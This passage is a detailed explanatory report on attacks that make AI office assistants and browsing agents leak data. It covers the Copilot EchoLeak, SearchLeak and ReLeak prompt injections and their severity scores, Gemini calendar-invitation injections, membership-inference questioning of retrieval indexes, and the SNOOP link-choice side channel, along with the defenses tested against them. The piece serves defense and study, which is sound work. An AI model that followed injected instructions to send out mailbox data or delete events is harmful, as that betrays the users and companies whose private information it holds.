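Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial reason to say this. Still, Microsoft's defenses against prompt injection stopped none of the three attacks. Microsoft also can't simply remove two of the three routes for sending data out, saving files and running code, because an assistant needs them for ordinary office work.

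| Attack | Reported to Microsoft | Fixed | Microsoft's CVSS score | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | Early 2025 | May 2025 | 9.3 | None, according to Microsoft |
| SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) | Before June 4, 2026 | By June 4, 2026 | 6.5 | None, according to Microsoft |
| ReLeak, code (CVE-2026-78501) | July 29 to August 20, 2026 | September 17, 2026 | 8.6 | None known to Cato |
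| ReLeak, files (CVE-2026-124132) | July 29 to August 20, 2026 | November 11, 2026 | Not yet public | None known to Cato |
| ReLeak, images (CVE-2026-124115) | July 29 to August 20, 2026 | November 15, 2026 | Not yet public | None known to Cato |

Cato's statement about exploitation is weaker evidence than Microsoft's because much of the stolen data would have passed through Microsoft's services, and Cato does not have the logs for those services.

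### Why SearchLeak has two scores

Microsoft gave SearchLeak a CVSS base score of 6.5, but the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which analyzes published CVE records, gave it 7.5. CVSS calculates this score from eight properties of a flaw, such as whether the attacker needs an account and how much data the attack exposes. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation* (2026) shows that the two agreed on all of these except whether a victim has to do anything. Microsoft said yes, because the victim has to click the link, and NVD said no.

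That one property is worth a full point. For a flaw like this, the score is the sum of an impact value and an exploitability value, rounded up to one decimal place. The impact value is 3.595 in both versions. The exploitability value is:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × U

The three numbers after 8.22 stand for an attack over a network, low complexity, and no need for an account. U is 0.62 if a victim has to act and 0.85 if not. The two results are:

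Microsoft: 3.595 + 2.835 = 6.430, rounded up to 6.5

NVD: 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, rounded up to 7.5

NVD gives its reason as "User Interaction not identified". Microsoft's one-sentence description of the flaw did not mention a click. The change history on cvefeed.io dates NVD's analysis to June 8, a week before Varonis explained the attack. NVD's analysts could see that Microsoft had marked user interaction as required, but they had no public account of what the user had to do. They gave the same reason for changing the scores of at least seven other Microsoft flaws in that report, so NVD seems to generally assume the worse case when a description doesn't mention user interaction. Microsoft was right to mark user interaction as required for the attack that Taler describes, since nothing happens until the victim clicks.

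The Next Web reported that NVD's entry also showed 6.5, which contradicts NVD's own report. NVD entries display both the vendor's score and NVD's, so readers can easily mistake one for the other.

The click that SearchLeak requires explains only part of the gap between its score of 6.5 and EchoLeak's 9.3. For EchoLeak but not SearchLeak, Microsoft also recorded a slight loss of integrity, meaning that the attacker could alter something, and a change of scope, meaning that the damage spread beyond the component with the flaw. EchoLeak would score 8.6 without the loss of integrity, 7.5 without the change of scope as well, and 6.5 if it also required a click. Both attacks used Copilot to send mailbox data to an outside server, and Microsoft does not explain in its SearchLeak advisory why the scope is different, so the scores are a poor guide to which attack exposed more.

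### Calendar invitations and Google's Gemini

Google's assistant, Gemini, had a similar weakness. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need*, hid instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents, and waited for the user to ask Gemini an ordinary question, such as what was on the calendar that week. They demonstrated 14 attack scenarios. Some disclosed data directly, for instance by opening a web address that contained details from the user's emails. Others disclosed no data and instead deleted calendar events or switched on a boiler in the user's home. The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analyzed as high or critical. They reported the attacks to Google in February 2025, and Google added confirmation steps for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. After these changes, the researchers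 lowered their risk ratings to between very low and medium.

### Confidential emails in Copilot's summaries

In early 2026, Copilot mishandled confidential email without any attacker being involved. Companies can label an email confidential and set a policy that stops Copilot from processing anything with that label. BleepingComputer reported in February that Copilot Chat had been summarizing such emails anyway if they were in a user's Sent Items or Drafts folder. Microsoft had known of the problem since January 21. It blamed a code error and began rolling out a fix in early February.

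Microsoft said that the fault gave nobody access to information they were not already authorized to see. If so, it was neither direct nor inferential disclosure, because an employee who reads a summary of their own draft learns nothing forbidden. Many customers still reasonably saw it as a leak, because they had set Copilot to exclude these emails and it had put them into the model's input anyway.

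That matters because the input can also include an email like the one in EchoLeak, which could cause a retrieved draft about the Halden merger to be sent out. The draft could also influence answers that the employee forwards to colleagues, who may not be entitled to read it. There is no evidence that either happened during those weeks, but the policy was meant to prevent both.

### Information disclosure or prompt injection

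Microsoft gave EchoLeak and SearchLeak the same CVE title, "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability". A CVE title describes the harm that a flaw can do, so the words "Information Disclosure" don't mean that these attacks are inferential information disclosure. Microsoft titled another Copilot flaw from 2026 a "Tampering Vulnerability" because it could let an attacker change something.

Microsoft lists the weakness that allowed SearchLeak as command injection. The EchoLeak record uses the term "AI command injection", which is close to Microsoft's 2023 name for prompt injection. The attacks therefore fit the severity scale's inference manipulation category, which covers prompt injection. EchoLeak also had features of three categories on OWASP's list, but Ravia considered prompt injection the best match.

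A CVE for a leak by inference would probably also have "information disclosure" in its title. If Microsoft fixed a flaw that let colleagues detect a merger from Copilot's refusals, the harm would still be the disclosure of information. Searching CVE titles for that phrase therefore can't show how many leaks were inferential.

Microsoft can't have used the input extraction row for SearchLeak or ReLeak's code flaw, because it rated both as critical and rates input extraction as important at most. The case for still classifying the attacks as inferential, under input extraction, is that EchoLeak's email was a specially crafted input, as in Microsoft's example of that type, and could recover the victim's earlier conversation with Copilot.

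SearchLeak's rating does not quite fit the prompt injection criteria either, because the attack requires a click, which should have lowered the rating to "important". Microsoft recorded the click in the advisory's CVSS score but still rated the flaw critical. It may have used its discretion or applied its older scale for online services. Researchers therefore can't rely on the table alone to predict a rating.

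The classification doesn't depend on the form in which the data arrives. In Taler's demonstration, the email title reached the attacker's log with underscores in place of spaces. An attacker could also have scrambled the text and unscrambled it later. Either way, the attacker gets the title itself without having to estimate anything.

### When the request itself is the signal

A small change would make such an attack inferential. Suppose the outsider in the earlier meeting-request example instead hides an instruction to load a picture from the outsider's server only if the mailbox mentions Halden. The picture's address is fixed and contains nothing from the mailbox, so the outsider learns about the merger only from whether the request arrives. The email, the retrieval and the image request could all work as they did in EchoLeak, but no private text would leave the company.

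The outsider is also less certain of the result. Suppose the chance of a merger is 10% to begin with. If the mailbox mentions Halden, there is a 60% chance that Copilot retrieves the email within a week and follows the instruction. If it doesn't, there is a 1% chance that the model loads the picture by mistake. When a request arrives:

P(merger | request) = (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.060 / 0.069 ≈ 87%

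If the week passes without a request, the estimate falls only to about 4%, because Copilot may never have retrieved the email. The outsider could remove most of this doubt by asking for a picture of a coffee cup if the answer is yes and a teapot if it is no. No request would then mean the attack had failed, and a request for either picture would give a fairly reliable answer.

This attack counts as inferential disclosure under the distinction Microsoft made in 2023, because the outsider learns a fact about the mailbox rather than anything written in it. There is some force to the objection that this is direct disclosure in code. The outsider decided in advance what each picture would mean, so a request for the coffee cup means "yes", whereas nobody arranges the meaning of a refusal in that way.

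This distinction becomes hard to defend as the number of requests grows. With 30 reliable yes/no answers, an outsider could recover a random nine-digit code in full, which should be treated as no less serious than a single request with the code in its address. Severity should be judged by what the attacker knows at the end, so a single yes/no answer about a merger can also be serious.

Analysts could disagree about the coffee-cup attack's CVSS score. Assuming that the attack requires no click and the scope is unchanged, an analyst who considers one yes/no fact a limited loss would rate the confidentiality impact low and score the attack 5.3. CVSS also allows a high confidentiality rating when a small amount of information could do serious harm. An analyst who applied that rule to an unannounced merger would score the attack 7.5.

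The change also affects which defenses work. A filter that looks for private text in outgoing addresses could catch the published attacks, at least when the text is not scrambled, but it would not flag the coffee cup. Blocking every request to unfamiliar servers would stop both, unless a trusted service such as Bing or Teams passes the request along.

The published attacks could also have leaked information by inference. Any request that reaches the attacker's server reveals that the victim uses Copilot and has recently asked it something. Ravia's long email had separate parts on onboarding, leave of absence and other subjects. If each part had used a different address, the attacker could have guessed the subject of the victim's question from which address was requested. An employee who asks about leave of absence may have a medical reason, and the attacker would learn that they had asked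 about it without receiving any text from the question.

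## Testing whether a document is in the assistant's index

Someone who has the text of a document can learn from an assistant whether the company has it too. Suppose a consultant obtains what looks like a draft contract between the finance director's company and Halden. It could be a forgery, or a plan that nobody pursued. If the company's assistant can answer detailed questions about the draft, the consultant has good reason to think it is genuine.

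Testing whether a document is in the assistant's index is a form of membership inference, and Microsoft's severity table has no row for it. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of attacks and defenses, traces how the technique moved from training data to indexes. A system tends to answer more accurately when its index holds the relevant material, and an attacker can measure the difference. In the Interrogation Attack, the attacker does this with ordinary questions. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, point out that membership attacks on the training data of large language models usually don't work well. An index is easier to attack because the search puts the exact document into the model's input.

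### Thirty questions about one document

The attacker needs the document's text, permission to ask the assistant questions, and a separate language model. They don't need to know which model or search method the assistant uses.

The attacker first uses a model to write a one-line description of the document and 30 yes/no questions about its details. The attacker then sends each question to the assistant, putting the description first so that the search will find the document if it is in the index. One test document was a paper on a magnetic sensor for ball-shaped robots. In a typical query, the attacker mentioned the sensor, asked whether such robots have a sealed outer shell, and requested "Yes", "No" or "I don't know" as the answer.

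A second model then reads the document and answers the same 30 questions, which gives the attacker an answer key. The assistant's score is:

score = (correct answers − λ × "I don't know" replies) / number of questions

Wrong answers count as zero. The penalty λ is there because assistants often replied "I don't know" when the document was missing, and Naseh and colleagues considered this stronger evidence of absence than a wrong answer. They treat λ as an adjustable setting. With a penalty of 0.5, an assistant that gets 27 questions right and doesn't know one scores:

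(27 − 0.5 × 1) / 30 ≈ 0.88

One that gets 12 right and doesn't know 14 scores:

(12 − 0.5 × 14) / 30 ≈ 0.17

An assistant that guessed every answer would score about 0.5, so the attacker has to decide how high a score must be before they conclude that a document is in the index. They do this by running the test on similar documents that are not in the index. This is easy in an office, because the attacker can write a few fake contracts and test those. The procedure costs less than two cents per document, not counting the cost of running the assistant.

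### Results on scientific papers

Naseh and colleagues tested the attack on three public collections of scientific and medical papers. For each collection, they used 1,000 documents in the index and 1,000 outside it. The assistants ran on four small models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and read the three closest documents before answering. GPT-4o reworded every question before the search, as some real systems do.

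One measure of the attack's success is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen document from the index scores higher than a randomly chosen one from outside it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Across the 12 combinations of model and collection, the attack's AUC ranged from 0.93 to 0.995.

Those figures make the attack look more effective than it is, because the AUC covers every threshold, including lenient ones that would produce far too many false alarms. The true positive rate at a strict threshold is more informative. When the threshold allowed 1% false positives, the attack found between 26% and 91% of the indexed documents. The 26% came from a combination with an AUC of 0.95.

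The researchers compared their method with three earlier attacks. They also checked how often GPT-4o, given a few examples, identified each attack's queries as attempts to probe the assistant's hidden input.

| Attack | What the attacker sends | Queries GPT-4o recognized | AUC | True positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-MIA | The text, with a question about whether it appears in the assistant's context | 100% | None (yes/no result only) | None |
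| S²MIA | The first half of the document, to see whether the reply resembles the original | 63% | 0.68–0.83 | 2–28% |
| MBA | The document with some words masked, for the assistant to fill in | 93% | 0.71–0.91 | 14–80% |
| Interrogation Attack | 30 ordinary yes/no questions | 1% | 0.93–0.995 | 26–91% |

Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, flagged 5% of the Interrogation Attack's questions and 12.6% of ordinary questions from a medical chatbot dataset. Making the filter stricter would mostly have flagged more legitimate questions.

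The Interrogation Attack's lead in accuracy depends partly on the assistant rewording questions. When Naseh and colleagues removed the rewording step and used Llama 3.1 as the assistant's model, the masked-word attack found 75% to 99% of indexed documents at a 1% false-positive rate, while the Interrogation Attack found 33% to 78%. The cruder masked-word attack is therefore the greater threat to a company whose assistant neither rewords nor filters questions.

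### How the test goes wrong

The attack misses some documents even though the search nearly always finds them. Sometimes the model can't answer the question from the text it is given. Occasionally the rewording ruins the question. For example, when rewording a question about a paper on dietary advice from dentists, GPT-4o replaced it with a statement that the answer was "I don't know".

False alarms have two main causes. First, the model may be able to answer from its training data. Llama 3.1 correctly answered 23 of 30 questions about one medical paper without seeing any documents. Even if it had replied "I don't know" to the other seven, it would have scored 0.65 with a penalty of 0.5 for each such reply. Second, the index may hold a similar document. For a paper on electricity network security that was not in the index, the search returned the same related survey for all 30 questions,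 and the model answered from that.

Company files would change both error rates. A model is unlikely to know the notice period in an unpublished contract, so prior knowledge should cause fewer false positives. But near-duplicates, which can also cause false positives, are common in offices. They include earlier drafts, standard templates and long email threads that quote one another. Naseh and colleagues removed near-duplicates of the absent documents from their test, so their false positive rates do not reflect this problem.

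Whether a near copy matters depends on what the attacker wants to know. The consultant wants to know whether a Halden contract exists, so finding version six instead of version seven is enough. But a near copy would mislead a company trying to prove that a rival has stolen one particular version.

Very short or generic documents are also poor targets, since a three-line email doesn't contain enough detail for 30 distinctive questions. Contracts, complaints and reports are long enough to test this way.

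### How much a hit proves

As with the earlier membership test on training data, a hit proves less when few of the candidates are real members. If the attack finds 90% of indexed documents at 1% false positives, a hit is about 99% reliable when half of the attacker's candidates are in the index. If only one in a thousand is, the result is very different:

P(in the index | hit) = (0.001 × 0.90) / (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 8%

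The table gives the same calculation for other cases, including the attack's weakest result.

| Share of candidates in the index | Reliability of a hit, 90% true positive rate | Reliability of a hit, 26% true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 96% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 21% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 3% |

A weak attack is therefore quite dangerous when the attacker starts with a good guess. The consultant has one document and a reason to suspect that it is genuine, so a hit would nearly confirm it. A competitor who tests thousands of plausible contracts would get mostly false alarms.

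This makes it hard to apply Microsoft's requirement that an attacker can reach sufficient confidence. The same flaw in the same assistant would let the consultant reach it by any reasonable standard, but not the competitor. It would help if researchers reporting such a flaw described a realistic attacker with a specific document.

The experiments also can't support claims about large-scale searching. If one candidate in a thousand is in the index, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000 for a hit to be 90% reliable. Each collection had 1,000 absent documents, so the smallest nonzero rate the experiments could measure was 1 in 1,000.

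Repeating the test would not help much either. If a similar document caused the first false alarm, another 30 questions would probably retrieve it again.

A low score is weaker evidence than a high one. If the consultant initially puts the chance that the document is in the index at 50%, and the test's true positive rate is 90%, a low score reduces that estimate to about 9%. With a true positive rate of 26%, the estimate falls only to about 43%.

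### When it matters in a company

The attack is useful only to someone who has the text, can question an assistant that searches the relevant files, and can't open those files. Permission trimming stops most such attackers, because it leaves files the user can't open out of the search, so they cannot affect the answers. For this defense to work, the assistant must also respond to forbidden files exactly as it does to missing ones. If it replies "You don't have access to that contract", the attacker learns from one question that the contract is in the index.

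Oversharing is less of a problem here than elsewhere, because a colleague who can reach the contract through a badly configured site can usually open it and doesn't need to infer anything.

The attack matters more when many people share one index that the assistant searches with its own broad permissions. A human resources department might give its help desk assistant access to all its files and let every employee ask it questions. A manager who already knows the full text of an anonymous complaint could then find out whether the department has received it.

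Assistants for customers often also answer from documents that the customers cannot see. *Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Vodafone's SuperTOBi. Most of its documents are presumably harmless, but if somebody added a supplier's draft contract by mistake, any customer could test whether it was there.

Trimming also offers no protection when an assistant answers outsiders on an employee's behalf. If the finance director's assistant drafts replies to incoming email, it searches with the director's permissions, whoever sent the email. A few open questions from a stranger about the terms of a deal might not look odd in the director's inbox, although thirty yes/no questions would.

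Nobody has shown how well these attacks work on a commercial office assistant. Naseh et al. and Nguyen et al. both built their own test systems from public papers and small models. A larger model would read a retrieved contract more reliably, which should help the attacker, but a commercial service may limit or monitor questions in ways these test systems did not.

### Fewer questions and rougher copies

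Yes/no questions are inefficient because an assistant can guess the answers. With five questions, an assistant that guessed every answer would get a perfect score about 3% of the time, so even requiring a perfect score could not keep false positives below 1%. When Nguyen and colleagues limited the Interrogation Attack to five questions, it found no indexed documents at a 1% false-positive rate in 11 of 12 combinations of model and collection.

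The MEntA attack asks the assistant five open questions about a document, such as which technique a paper proposes and what evidence it reports. The attacker splits each reply into sentences and uses a small language model to check whether the document supports any of them. To calculate the score, the attacker subtracts the number of refusals from the number of replies with at least one supported sentence, then divides the result by five. Four supported replies and one refusal would give 0.6.

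MEntA found 31% to 91% of indexed documents at a 1% false positive rate, about the same range as the Interrogation Attack achieved with 30 questions. The comparison is only approximate because the two experiments used different search models and Naseh and colleagues reworded the questions. Nguyen and colleagues checked whether the description in front of each question gave away the answers. With the search turned off, the AUC fell to about 0.5, the level of chance, so the signal came from the retrieved documents. The published example includes an instruction to answer only "I don't know" if the context is insufficient, which few people would write in an email to a finance director.

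*E-MIA* (Guan, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) still uses many questions but makes the answers harder to guess. It gives the assistant a 28-question exam of true/false, multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank items about details such as dates, definitions and section numbers. The attack found 91% to 99.8% of indexed documents at a 1% false positive rate. Its best result at a 0.5% false positive rate was also 99.8%, but even then, if one candidate document in a thousand were in the index, only about 17% of the documents it flagged would be indexed.

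These attacks all assume that the attacker has the document's exact text. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot, 2026) studies an attacker who has only a paraphrase. The target is a service that stores solved examples, each with a passage, a question and an answer, and shows the model the example closest to the user's passage. A help desk that keeps old tickets with their solutions could work this way.

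In the simpler of their two attacks, the attacker sends the question with only the beginning of the passage, then repeats it with more and more of the text. If the model answers correctly before it has seen the relevant part, the stored example probably supplied the answer. The attacker therefore divides each answer's similarity to the correct one by the number of words sent, so a correct answer after ten words counts ten times as much as one after a hundred.

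On news articles, with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, this attack found about 27% of the stored examples at a 1% false positive rate, with an AUC of 0.89. When it used only the shortest tenth of the beginnings, these figures fell to 20% and 0.80. The attack can still take dozens of requests per passage.

The results suggest that a manager might be able to test whether a complaint is in the index without having an exact copy. They don't show that the test would work from memory of a complaint skimmed months ago. A language model wrote the paraphrases by swapping in synonyms and switching sentences between active and passive, which preserves far more detail than human memory does.

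### Detecting questions that are too specific

These attacks contain little suspicious wording for a filter to detect. *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) presents Mirabel, a method that examines the search results instead, because an attacker's question is usually much closer to one stored document than to all the others.

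Mirabel takes the similarity between the question and every document, sets aside the highest value, and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the rest. It then estimates how high the top value could get by chance among n documents. The threshold is:

τ = μ + σ√(2 ln n) + cσ / √(2 ln n)

The constant c sets how strict the test is. With c set to 2.97, the closest document would exceed the threshold by chance 5% of the time. For an index of 10,000 documents with a mean similarity of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the threshold is about 0.55. If the closest document's similarity is above that, Mirabel hides the document and lets the assistant answer from the next closest ones. The attacker should then see much the same replies as if the document were absent.

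In tests by Choi and colleagues, this reduced the Interrogation Attack's average accuracy from about 85% to 53%, where guessing gives 50%. The assistant's performance on ordinary trivia questions fell only from 73% to 70%. The researchers also tried differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise so that no single document can affect the output much. That reduced trivia performance to about 26%, which few companies would accept.

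The trivia questions are an easy test for Mirabel because several Wikipedia passages often contain the same fact. When Nguyen and colleagues tested it on harmless questions about specific scientific documents, it flagged 52% to 88% of the questions. On one collection, it flagged 52% of the harmless questions but only 45% of MEntA's.

Office work consists largely of specific questions. An employee who asks about the notice period in the Halden contract needs that one contract, but Mirabel might hide it because the question matches it so well. The assistant would then answer from another contract or say that it doesn't know. Hiding the contract might also reveal that it is in the index. If a vague question about it gets a better answer than a precise one, an attacker who knows about the defense could conclude that the contract is there.

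Kulkarni and colleagues adapted a defense for their example-based service. It queries the model several times with the same question but different stored examples, collects the most common words from the replies, and has the model write a final answer from those words. In most cases this lowered the true positive rates at strict thresholds, by up to a factor of five. The defense suits a help desk with many similar tickets better than a file index, where the right answer may appear in only one document and its words would then be too rare to be collected.

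Nguyen and colleagues suggest limiting how much a person can learn about any one document over time. A company could count how often someone's questions retrieve the same restricted file. This would flag someone who asks 30 questions about a complaint more easily than someone who asks five, but it would also flag a lawyer working on the case.

### Recovering a secret by serial questions

An attacker who doesn't have the document could try to guess its text. For example, someone who knows the company's standard redundancy letter could insert each colleague's name and test every version. The Interrogation Attack would work poorly here, because a real letter to one colleague would supply nearly all the right answers for the versions naming other colleagues. The attacker would do better to ask only about the part that varies, which turns the test into a search for an unknown fact.

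Balashov and colleagues study this kind of search, which repeatedly halves the possibilities, as in the earlier example of the nine-digit code. In one example, the attacker claims to be debugging a naming system and asks whether a first digit above five would cause a sorting problem. They report recovering secrets such as access keys with yes/no questions more than 99% of the time. In another case, an attacker reconstructed a 500-word confidential report with 90% accuracy in 20 turns.

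The second result can't have come from yes/no answers, because twenty of them carry at most 20 bits and a 500-word report contains thousands. The model must have supplied whole phrases or sentences, so this was mainly direct disclosure spread across the answers.

The study's results also call for caution because its company is hypothetical and the researchers generated the conversations for their detector in the laboratory. They call their graph of leakage over successive questions illustrative, so its curves are not measurements. They also report in one place that the detector catches 96% of multi-stage attacks at a 5% false alarm rate, and in another that it catches 75%.

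The experiments also do not show how often a real assistant would cooperate. In the simulation, the assistant's input includes a document that the attacker has no right to see. Balashov and colleagues themselves recommend that the search return nothing relevant in that situation, which would leave the model with no secret to reveal unless it had learned it in training.

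## Reading private context from the web pages an agent chooses

An outsider who can't question a company's assistant can still learn from it if the assistant visits the outsider's website. An agent browsing the web generally opens the links that suit its task. If a page offers links on clearly different subjects, the site's owner can see in the server log which one the agent requested and infer what it is working on. The agent sends no private text, because its request contains only an address that the site supplied.

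Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, turned this idea into an attack named SNOOP. In their example, a user asks an agent why influenza can be deadlier than COVID-19 for children. The agent follows a link for further references from a medical website to the attacker's site. There, it chooses "Biological Mechanisms" over "Clinical Outcomes", and on the next page "Immune Response" over "Pathogenesis". From these choices, the attacker learns one part of the task without seeing the question.

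SNOOP relies on the agent picking a link that looks useful for its work. It doesn't require stolen text in a web address, as in the Copilot email attacks, or a hidden instruction, as in the coffee-cup example.

### Six signals in a web request

Liang and colleagues compared six kinds of signal that a website can read from an agent's requests. In each test, the attacker had to identify which of four subjects the agent was working on, which takes 2 bits of information.

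| Signal | What the website observes | Maximum capacity | Trials with a signal | Correct when there was a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Whether the agent makes an optional request | 1 bit | 95.8% | 89.6% |
| Choice | Which of k links it opens | log₂ k (2 bits for four links) | 98.7% | 93.8% |
| Count | How many times it asks for the next item in a list | log₂ k (2 bits for four counts) | 90.2% | 73.5% |
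| Order | The order in which it opens m pages | log₂ m! (2.6 bits for three pages) | 94.1% | 67.9% |
| Timing | How long it waits, sorted into b ranges | log₂ b (2 bits for four ranges) | 87.3% | 58.6% |
| Size | How much of a file it downloads, sorted into b ranges | log₂ b (2 bits for four ranges) | 41.5% | 62.4% |

The choice signal works best because it needs only one request, of a kind the agent would make anyway, and the address identifies the subject. The presence signal needs two rounds to distinguish four subjects, and a missing request may mean only that the agent skipped a step.

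The other signals depend on how agents handle web pages. A repeated request can be served from a stored copy of the page, which makes the count too low. Some agents open several pages at once, which scrambles the order. Network delays make the timing less precise, and an agent that always downloads whole files gives no size signal.

The accuracy figures exclude trials in which no signal arrived. Over all trials, the attacker identified the subject 93% of the time from choice (0.987 × 0.938) but only 26% of the time from size, about the same as guessing.

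Errors also reduce the information in each signal. If wrong picks fall equally on the three other links, a choice among four links carries:

2 + 0.938 × log₂ 0.938 + 0.062 × log₂ (0.062 / 3) ≈ 1.57 bits

The same calculation gives 0.37 bits for timing, although timing and choice each have a maximum of 2 bits. An attacker would need about four timing signals to learn as much as from one choice.

### Narrowing the possibilities over several rounds

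Suppose the finance director asks a browsing agent which authorities would have to approve the purchase of a company like Halden. The agent reads a law firm's article and follows a link to further references on an outsider's site. The first page there has four links, about buying a company, raising money, cutting staff and defending a lawsuit. The agent opens the one about buying a company. The next page has links about valuation, financing, regulatory approval and combining the two workforces, and the agent opens the one about regulatory approval.

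Two rounds of four options each distinguish 4 × 4 = 16 possibilities, or log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Although neither page mentions Halden, the outsider has learned that somebody is looking into regulatory approval for an acquisition, which is valuable if they know whose agent it is.

If the attacker reads each pick correctly 93.8% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets both right about 88% of the time (0.938²). Putting all 16 options on one page would work much worse. When Liang and colleagues went from four links to 16, accuracy fell to 50%. With links that overlapped in meaning, it fell from 62% to 13%. Guessing among 16 links would be right about 6% of the time.

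Assuming that errors are independent overestimates accuracy over longer sequences. The predicted accuracy after four rounds is 77% (0.938⁴), but the measured accuracy was 49%. The options in later rounds are more alike, so each pick is less reliable. Still, an attacker who tried to learn the same level of detail in one step succeeded only 14% of the time.

SNOOP therefore arranges its guesses in a tree. It starts with a general list of fields that does not depend on the user's question or on the page where the agent found the link. Each pick leads to a narrower set of options. An agent that chose "stress", for example, might next see links on stress from work, family, money or study. With four options per round, four rounds can distinguish 256 possibilities while showing the agent only 16 links.

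Real agents sometimes ignore pages, or leave and return later while working on a different part of the task. SNOOP saves its progress on the attacker's server and resumes when the agent returns. If a round fails, it repeats the same options, then goes back to broader ones, and finally tries another part of the task.

### How much SNOOP recovered

Liang and colleagues tested SNOOP on four agents. Codex and OpenHands are general-purpose agents that people use largely for programming, while IterResearch and Open Deep Research write research reports. Each ran on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The agents worked on 500 questions from StackExchange and 378 conversation turns from TREC iKAT, a research dataset with written profiles of 26 user personas.

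The attacker tried to recover the main concepts in each question and, from the conversations, facts in the user's profile such as location or occupation. The researchers scored the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of the attacker's answers that are correct) and recall (the share of the true items that the attacker found).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. If a question has five concepts and the attacker lists 20, including all five, recall is 100% but precision is 25%, so F1 is only 0.40.

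The scoring also gives half a point for a near miss, such as "endocrine disease" when the true concept is type 2 diabetes. An attacker who finds four of five concepts exactly and comes close on the fifth has precision and recall of 4.5/5, which gives an F1 of 0.90.

SNOOP recovered the concepts in StackExchange questions with an average F1 of 0.89, and user profiles with an average of 0.80. It needed about six rounds per query. It did especially well on finance and on work and education, at 0.93 each, and worst on technology, at 0.63. The finance and work results are concerning for companies, since office research is often about money and staff.

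The attacker was less successful at inferring what the user wanted to do with a subject, such as compare options or get a recommendation. SNOOP inferred this correctly for 70% of StackExchange questions and 65% of conversation turns. An outsider might therefore learn that a director is reading about acquisitions without knowing whether the company wants to buy or fears being bought.

The F1 scores for concepts cover only the 94% of StackExchange trials and 83% of conversation trials in which the attacker could read the sequence of picks. If the remaining trials count as zero, F1 is roughly 0.84 for StackExchange questions and falls from 0.79 to about 0.66 for conversation turns.

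Even those figures assume that the link is well placed. The researchers ran the tasks on a stored copy of about 42,000 web pages. They first checked which pages the agents opened early, then added the same short reference link to 2,600 of them. A real attacker would have to guess which pages an unknown user's agent will read and then get a link onto them. That would be easy for an attacker who owns a popular reference site, but not for most outsiders.

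A language model reconstructed the questions from the agent's picks, so it might have been guessing likely questions without much evidence. To check this, the researchers replaced the real picks with random ones. F1 for Codex on GPT-5.5 then fell from 0.81 to 0.10 on StackExchange questions, with failed trials counted as zero, so the information did come from the agent's choices.

A user would probably not notice the attack from reading the finished answer. In the same setup, the agent's answers covered 87% of the reference concepts, down from 93%, and the typical answer became about 1.3 times as long.

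SNOOP does not fit neatly into Microsoft's severity table. It reconstructs the meaning of a question closely enough to resemble input extraction, but the attacker never prompts the model. The attacker only puts pages where the agent will find them, which may not count as using the model.

### Defenses that approve the request

Liang and colleagues tried four existing defenses against SNOOP. Spotlighting marks web text so that the model treats it as data, not instructions. The Firewalls defense removes suspected injections from incoming pages and unnecessary details from outgoing requests. Task Shield blocks actions that do not serve the user's task. Fides labels data by confidentiality and trust and checks outgoing actions against those labels.

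None of them lowered F1 by more than 0.03. They had slightly more effect on how often the attack worked at all, reducing the share of StackExchange trials that produced readable picks from 94% to between 87% and 92%.

These defenses fail because the request looks legitimate. In the Halden example, the link to regulatory approval contains no private words, the page has no instructions for the agent, and opening the link serves the director's task. Approving the request would be correct under Task Shield's criterion.

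Injected instructions that told the agent to send private data out succeeded in only 0.38% of trials. The comparison somewhat favors SNOOP, because an explicit attack counted as successful only if the complete secret arrived word for word, while SNOOP got credit for partial matches. The result still shows that an agent can resist instructions to leak private data and yet leak it through the pages it chooses.

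### Downloading pages the agent does not need

Liang and colleagues propose selection-obfuscated retrieval (SOR), a defense that hides the agent's choice of pages. When the agent reaches a page, SOR downloads the linked pages up to a fixed limit, regardless of what the user asked. The agent then chooses among the local copies, where the website can't see what it reads. If the task needs more pages, SOR adds randomly selected ones and requests them all in random order.

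In the Halden example, the outsider's first page would receive requests for all four subjects. An agent researching a lawsuit would send it the same four requests.

SOR reduced F1 to 0.39 for both StackExchange concepts and user profiles, almost entirely by lowering precision. For the StackExchange questions, precision fell from 87% to 29%, while recall fell only from 92% to 91%. The attacker still identified nearly all of the correct concepts, but most of the concepts it listed were wrong.

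An attacker who lists everything on offer can get an F1 of about 0.39 even if the requests reveal nothing, as in the example of 20 concepts, so this score does not mean that 39% of the secret still leaks. The leak depends on whether the attacker can tell which entries are right, which F1 alone doesn't measure. Some information could remain in the later requests, where SOR has to include the pages that the task needs.

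The main cost is extra downloading.

| Average per query | StackExchange, without SOR | StackExchange, with SOR | Conversations, without SOR | Conversations, with SOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages fetched | 6.5 | 27.9 | 5.9 | 26.4 |
| Text processed by the model (tokens) | 23,800 | 31,300 | 27,800 | 31,800 |
| Model time | 224 seconds | 285 seconds | 173 seconds | 223 seconds |

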